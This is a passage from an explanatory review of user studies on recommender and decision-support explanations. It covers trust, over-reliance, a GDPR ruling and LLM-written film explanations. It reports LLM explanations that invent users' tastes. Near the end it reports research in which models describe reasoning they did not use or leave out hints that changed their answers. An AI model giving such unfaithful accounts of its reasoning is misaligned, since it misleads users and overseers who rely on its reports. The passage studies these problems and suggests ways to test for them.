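| Lay user, films seen | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Films seen | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The prompt in the first row gave the writing model no facts about the user's tastes or the algorithm. Without such facts, the model made up films the user had supposedly watched or genres the user supposedly liked. People still gave these explanations the highest average rating, and they gave the lowest to the only explanations based on the recommender's real path.

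The first four versions differ by only 0.14 points, so the main gap is between the bare path and the rest. That is not enough to conclude that people prefer invented reasons. The bare path also produced the shortest texts, about 28 words in a single sentence. Longer explanations received higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from models (0.51), and both groups also rated harder-to-read texts higher. Participants may have given higher ratings to full paragraphs regardless of their content.

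A fairer test would have compared an invented paragraph with an equally long one based on the real path. Six of the 18 prompts combined the path with the user's films, but the human participants saw none of the resulting explanations. The model judges did, and rated them on average only 0.25 points above the bare path. This suggests that length is not the only reason for the models' preference, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of people.

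The participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, so they could not check an invented taste against their own. Wardatzky and colleagues accept that users may notice such errors more easily in their own recommendations. Even so, it is worrying that, of the six statements, participants agreed most (3.78 on average) that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. An explanation that misstates what the user has watched is unlikely to do that. This illustrates why Nunes and Jannach wanted more than questionnaires.

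People who rated the same version disagreed widely, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. This measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The average ratings still differed reliably between versions, but they are a poor guide to what any one user will like.

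Agreement among the models did not reach 0.67 either, on any version or question. The models agreed much more on which explanations were better than on exact scores, since some models were stricter than others. A designer who only wants to discard weak versions needs the order more than the exact scores. Models and people both ranked the bare path last, but the models' top choice was the version based only on the films seen, which people ranked fourth.

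The judges' ratings also call for caution because one of the fourteen models that gave them also wrote the explanations, and earlier research has found that models tend to rate text from their own family more highly. Most of the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the agreement figures may not hold for current models. Larger models generally agreed more closely with people, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend judges with at least 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also advise keeping the writing prompt short and testing each question before relying on a model's answers to it.

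Finally, they recommend checking the facts separately, because neither people nor models reliably detected untrue explanations. For the film recommender, this would mean confirming that the user has watched every film the explanation lists as watched, and that the stated reason matches the path the algorithm followed.

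## Whether explanations earn trust

Many researchers add explanations to a system hoping that people will trust it more. The review's last question was what their user studies had concluded. The results on trust look encouraging, but they don't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

### What the user studies concluded

The studies differed too much for Nunes and Jannach to average their results, so they listed each study's main stated conclusions and recorded whether the explanation had improved the outcome, worsened it or made no difference. They did not question these conclusions or infer anything further from the data. They also gave every entry the same weight, so a study of seven people counts as much as one of several hundred, and a slight improvement counts as much as a large one.

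The table below counts their entries for five outcomes.

| Outcome | Better than no explanation | Better than another explanation | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trust | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisfaction | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Persuasiveness | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the studies Nunes and Jannach reviewed, explanations mostly increased trust and transparency and never reduced them. But the evidence on trust is thin. Four comparisons found more trust with an explanation than without one, and two of them come from the same three robotics researchers. Only one comparison found more trust with one explanation than with another, and it comes from a study of seven clinicians.

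Later research has also found that explanations can reduce trust. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues in which a system recommended fitness plans to 341 people. Users trusted its recommendations less when the explanations revealed that it relied on their friends' social media activity.

Explanations that used social information, such as the ratings of friends or similar users, were usually the most persuasive. In one exception, reasons based on the customer's own preferences persuaded people better than "people also viewed". Explanations based on keywords made people less likely to accept the advice in one study.

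Explanations often reduced efficiency because users had more to read. One of the two favourable comparisons with other explanations also looks doubtful, because tag clouds are credited with saving time in the experiment on ten film explanations, although participants took longer to read them.

Effectiveness had the most entries and the most conflicting ones. Nunes and Jannach suspect that the accuracy of the underlying system and the subject of the advice affected the results. In a study by Ehrlich and colleagues, explanations made no difference overall, but a closer analysis showed that they helped when the system had offered the correct recommendation and not when it hadn't.

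### A robot with a faulty camera

The most informative study on this point, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), used robots that differed in reliability. Participants searched a simulated town with a robot scout, which scanned each of eight buildings and reported whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again.

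One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes reported that a building was safe when there were gunmen inside. Some participants received only the robot's recommendation, and others also received a confidence figure, such as 78%, or a description of what each sensor had detected. Each participant completed three missions with the same robot, and the analysis covered 140 people.

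| Average result | No explanation | Confidence figure | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Feeling of understanding its decisions (out of 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| **Robot that was always right** | | | |
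| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Both explanations significantly increased trust, correct decisions and successful missions with the faulty robot, but made no significant difference on any measure with the other robot. The review therefore lists the study twice, as a positive result for low robot ability and a neutral one for high robot ability.

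The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often people followed bad advice. Wang and colleagues put the share of wrong recommendations at 16.7%. Participants decided correctly if they followed a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one. The share of all decisions in which they followed a wrong recommendation is therefore

(share followed − share correct + 16.7) / 2.

Without an explanation, this gives (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) / 2 = 9.5%, so participants followed a little over half of the wrong recommendations. With the confidence figure, it gives 4.7%, so they followed a little over a quarter. By the same calculation, the share of right recommendations that participants rejected fell from about 22% to 4%. These are only estimates, because restarting a failed mission changed how many right and wrong recommendations people saw.

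*Warranted trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Some of the extra trust in the faulty robot was probably warranted, since people who received explanations could use its advice more safely. But their ratings were less well adjusted to the robot's faults than their decisions were, since they rated its ability almost as highly as other participants rated the perfect robot's.

The confidence figure could help because it sometimes fell when the robot made an error. If the camera missed a gunman, another sensor sometimes contradicted it, which lowered the robot's confidence. But people who saw only this figure could not tell how the robot had reached its decision, or that the camera was to blame. Wang and colleagues found it concerning that these people still felt they understood the decision-making process.

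### More trust, but no better diagnoses

The review defines trust as a perception, so an increase in trust doesn't show that the trust is warranted. For example, in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) asked seven clinicians without specialist knowledge to diagnose fictional patients with balance problems. After entering a patient's details, the clinicians saw a suggested diagnosis and had to accept or reject it. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made half of them wrong.

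Both versions of the program showed a confidence percentage. One also listed every fact that matched the diagnosis, including the patient's medical history, symptoms and examination results. The other listed only the examination results.

| Result | All matching facts | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians whose trust rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
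| Right diagnoses rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Correct decisions overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Nunes and Jannach count the study by Bussone and colleagues as a positive result for trust. The study reported that the fuller explanation increased trust but also led to *over-reliance*, with clinicians accepting wrong suggestions. One clinician accepted a wrong diagnosis and commented, "The system knows more than me." Nunes and Jannach don't discuss the over-reliance.

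The evidence for over-reliance is weak. One clinician in the group with the fuller explanation completed only four cases, three of them with wrong diagnoses, and accepted the diagnosis in all four. Excluding this clinician, the group accepted 8 of 12 wrong diagnoses, just one more than the other group. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small. They also had no group without explanations, so the study can't support their view that leaving explanations out would make matters worse. The study does show that trust can rise without any gain in accuracy, since both groups were right in just under 60% of cases.

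Unlike the robot's explanations, these gave the clinicians little help in spotting an error. The researchers had assigned high and low percentages equally to right and wrong diagnoses, and the program listed only facts in favour of its suggestion. Several clinicians asked to see the evidence against the diagnosis, such as a contradictory test result, because it could give them a reason to reject the suggestion. They also wanted to see the other conditions that might fit and how much each finding had counted.

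### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Larger studies since then confirm the risk of over-reliance. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation in clinical decision support and concluded that explanations in general can lead users to over-rely on AI recommendations.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the results from the robot study. A source people can check or a visible contradiction may help them recognise an error in a way that a fluent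 argument doesn't.

Researchers still often study the effects of explanations on perceptions, behavior and outcomes separately. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) review 107 experiments and argue that the field lacks a clear account of how explanations change users' perceptions, and how those perceptions change what users do and achieve. A study of trust therefore needs to record both whether people trust the system and whether they follow its bad advice.

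Nunes and Jannach don't treat trust as sufficient. Their taxonomy includes effectiveness as a purpose of explanations, and one of its goals for the provider is to improve users' decisions by detecting possible flaws in the system. A hospital that chose this goal would have to check whether doctors noticed wrong diagnoses, and a higher trust rating would not be enough. But the provider chooses the goal, and because the review has no user studies on debugging, a hospital cannot learn from it which explanations would reveal a flaw.

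### Reasons the system did not use

Black-box explanations raise the problem of warranted trust most directly, because the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Nunes and Jannach wanted more of them even though they reduce transparency. They cited complexity and confidentiality as practical reasons, but also thought such explanations could be more useful, since experience with expert systems had shown that people gained more from learning why an option was suitable than from a record of the program's reasoning.

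Nunes and Jannach cautioned that black-box explanations might not be appropriate when a system makes decisions about individuals on its own, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people rights against such decisions. In these cases, they wrote, systems must provide transparent explanations.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. It could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A complex formula or a detailed description of every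 step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would fail this test. But the ruling doesn't require the agency to show the customer its algorithm. A lender can rerun the same system with a higher income and report that the application would then have succeeded. That explanation is true of the system that made the decision, even though producing it requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. For designers, it therefore matters more whether an explanation correctly describes the system's behaviour than whether the program that wrote it examined those workings.

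The Court also held that a company can't refuse to disclose the information simply because it considers it a trade secret. The company must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

These rights apply to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a film recommendation would not normally qualify. They can also cover advice to a human decision-maker. In 2023, the same Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

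### Explanations written by language models

Language models make it easy to produce black-box explanations that sound personal. They also make the taxonomy's distinction between transparency and perceived transparency more important, because a reader can't tell from the text whether the stated reason is the one the system used.

In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) studied this with a film recommender whose calculations people can interpret. It describes each user as a mixture of five types of viewer, such as one who likes dark psychological films. Suppose one type would give a film 5 stars and another would give it 3. For a user who is 60% the first type and 40% the second, the predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 stars.

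Students and staff at a Belgian university rated ten films each, and 326 of them later judged three recommendations. One group saw no explanations. For the others, a language model wrote explanations based on the viewer types, on films the person had liked, or on both. The recommender doesn't directly use a list of liked films to pick a new one, so an explanation such as "because you enjoyed *Interstellar*" doesn't describe how it calculated the recommendation.

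Participants nevertheless rated the explanations based on liked films as more transparent than those based on the viewer types. They felt they better understood why the system had recommended the film and how the system worked in general. The differences were small, and Manderlier and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the three kinds of explanation. Explanations also had no significant effect on how much people liked the recommended films.

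The comparison was not entirely fair to the explanations based on viewer types, because the researchers had told the language model not to mention the calculation or the weights of the types. One explanation recommended *Forrest Gump* for its epic, emotional story and deep characters, which reveals nothing about how the recommender works. Liked films also influenced the recommendations indirectly, because the recommender worked out each person's mixture of types from their ratings. The experiment therefore shows that explanations naming familiar films can make a system seem more transparent even when they describe its workings less accurately, but not that people prefer a false account to a true one.

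Feng and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of 759 participants in the United States. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, wrote one group general explanations of why a film was worth watching and another group explanations that linked the film to ones they had seen. A third group received recommendations without explanations.

| Average rating (out of 7) | No explanation | General explanation | Linked to films seen |
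|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scrutability combined | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Linking the film to the person's history significantly improved both ratings. A general explanation did not improve trust or transparency, and it made people less willing to watch the film than no explanation did. A smaller experiment with 140 people and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supported the main results.

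The higher ratings for transparency need not mean that people understood the system better. The researchers gave the language model a film and a viewing history and told it to show how the film appealed to someone with that history. The model would have described a connection however the film had been chosen. The system also knew only which films people had seen, not whether they had liked them. Feng and colleagues warn that a language model may treat a viewing history as a list of preferences, and that users may lose trust when it attributes tastes to them that they don't have. Even the group without explanations gave an average of 4.94 for transparency, trust and scrutability, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that users received an explanation.

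In these experiments, a language model explained a film it had been given. Research suggests that when a model gives the advice itself, its explanation often doesn't describe how it reached that advice, though people might expect it to. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the approximate sum while another works out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

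In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor thought a certain answer was correct. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. But the results show that even a detailed account of a model's reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

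A designer can use the same method to check explanations in an advice-giving system. If a model recommends a phone and the explanation lists long battery life as the main reason, the designer can lower the battery figure and run the model again. If the model still recommends the phone, battery life alone did not determine the recommendation. Repeating this for many recommendations would show how often the stated reasons are reliable, which a questionnaire about trust or transparency cannot do.
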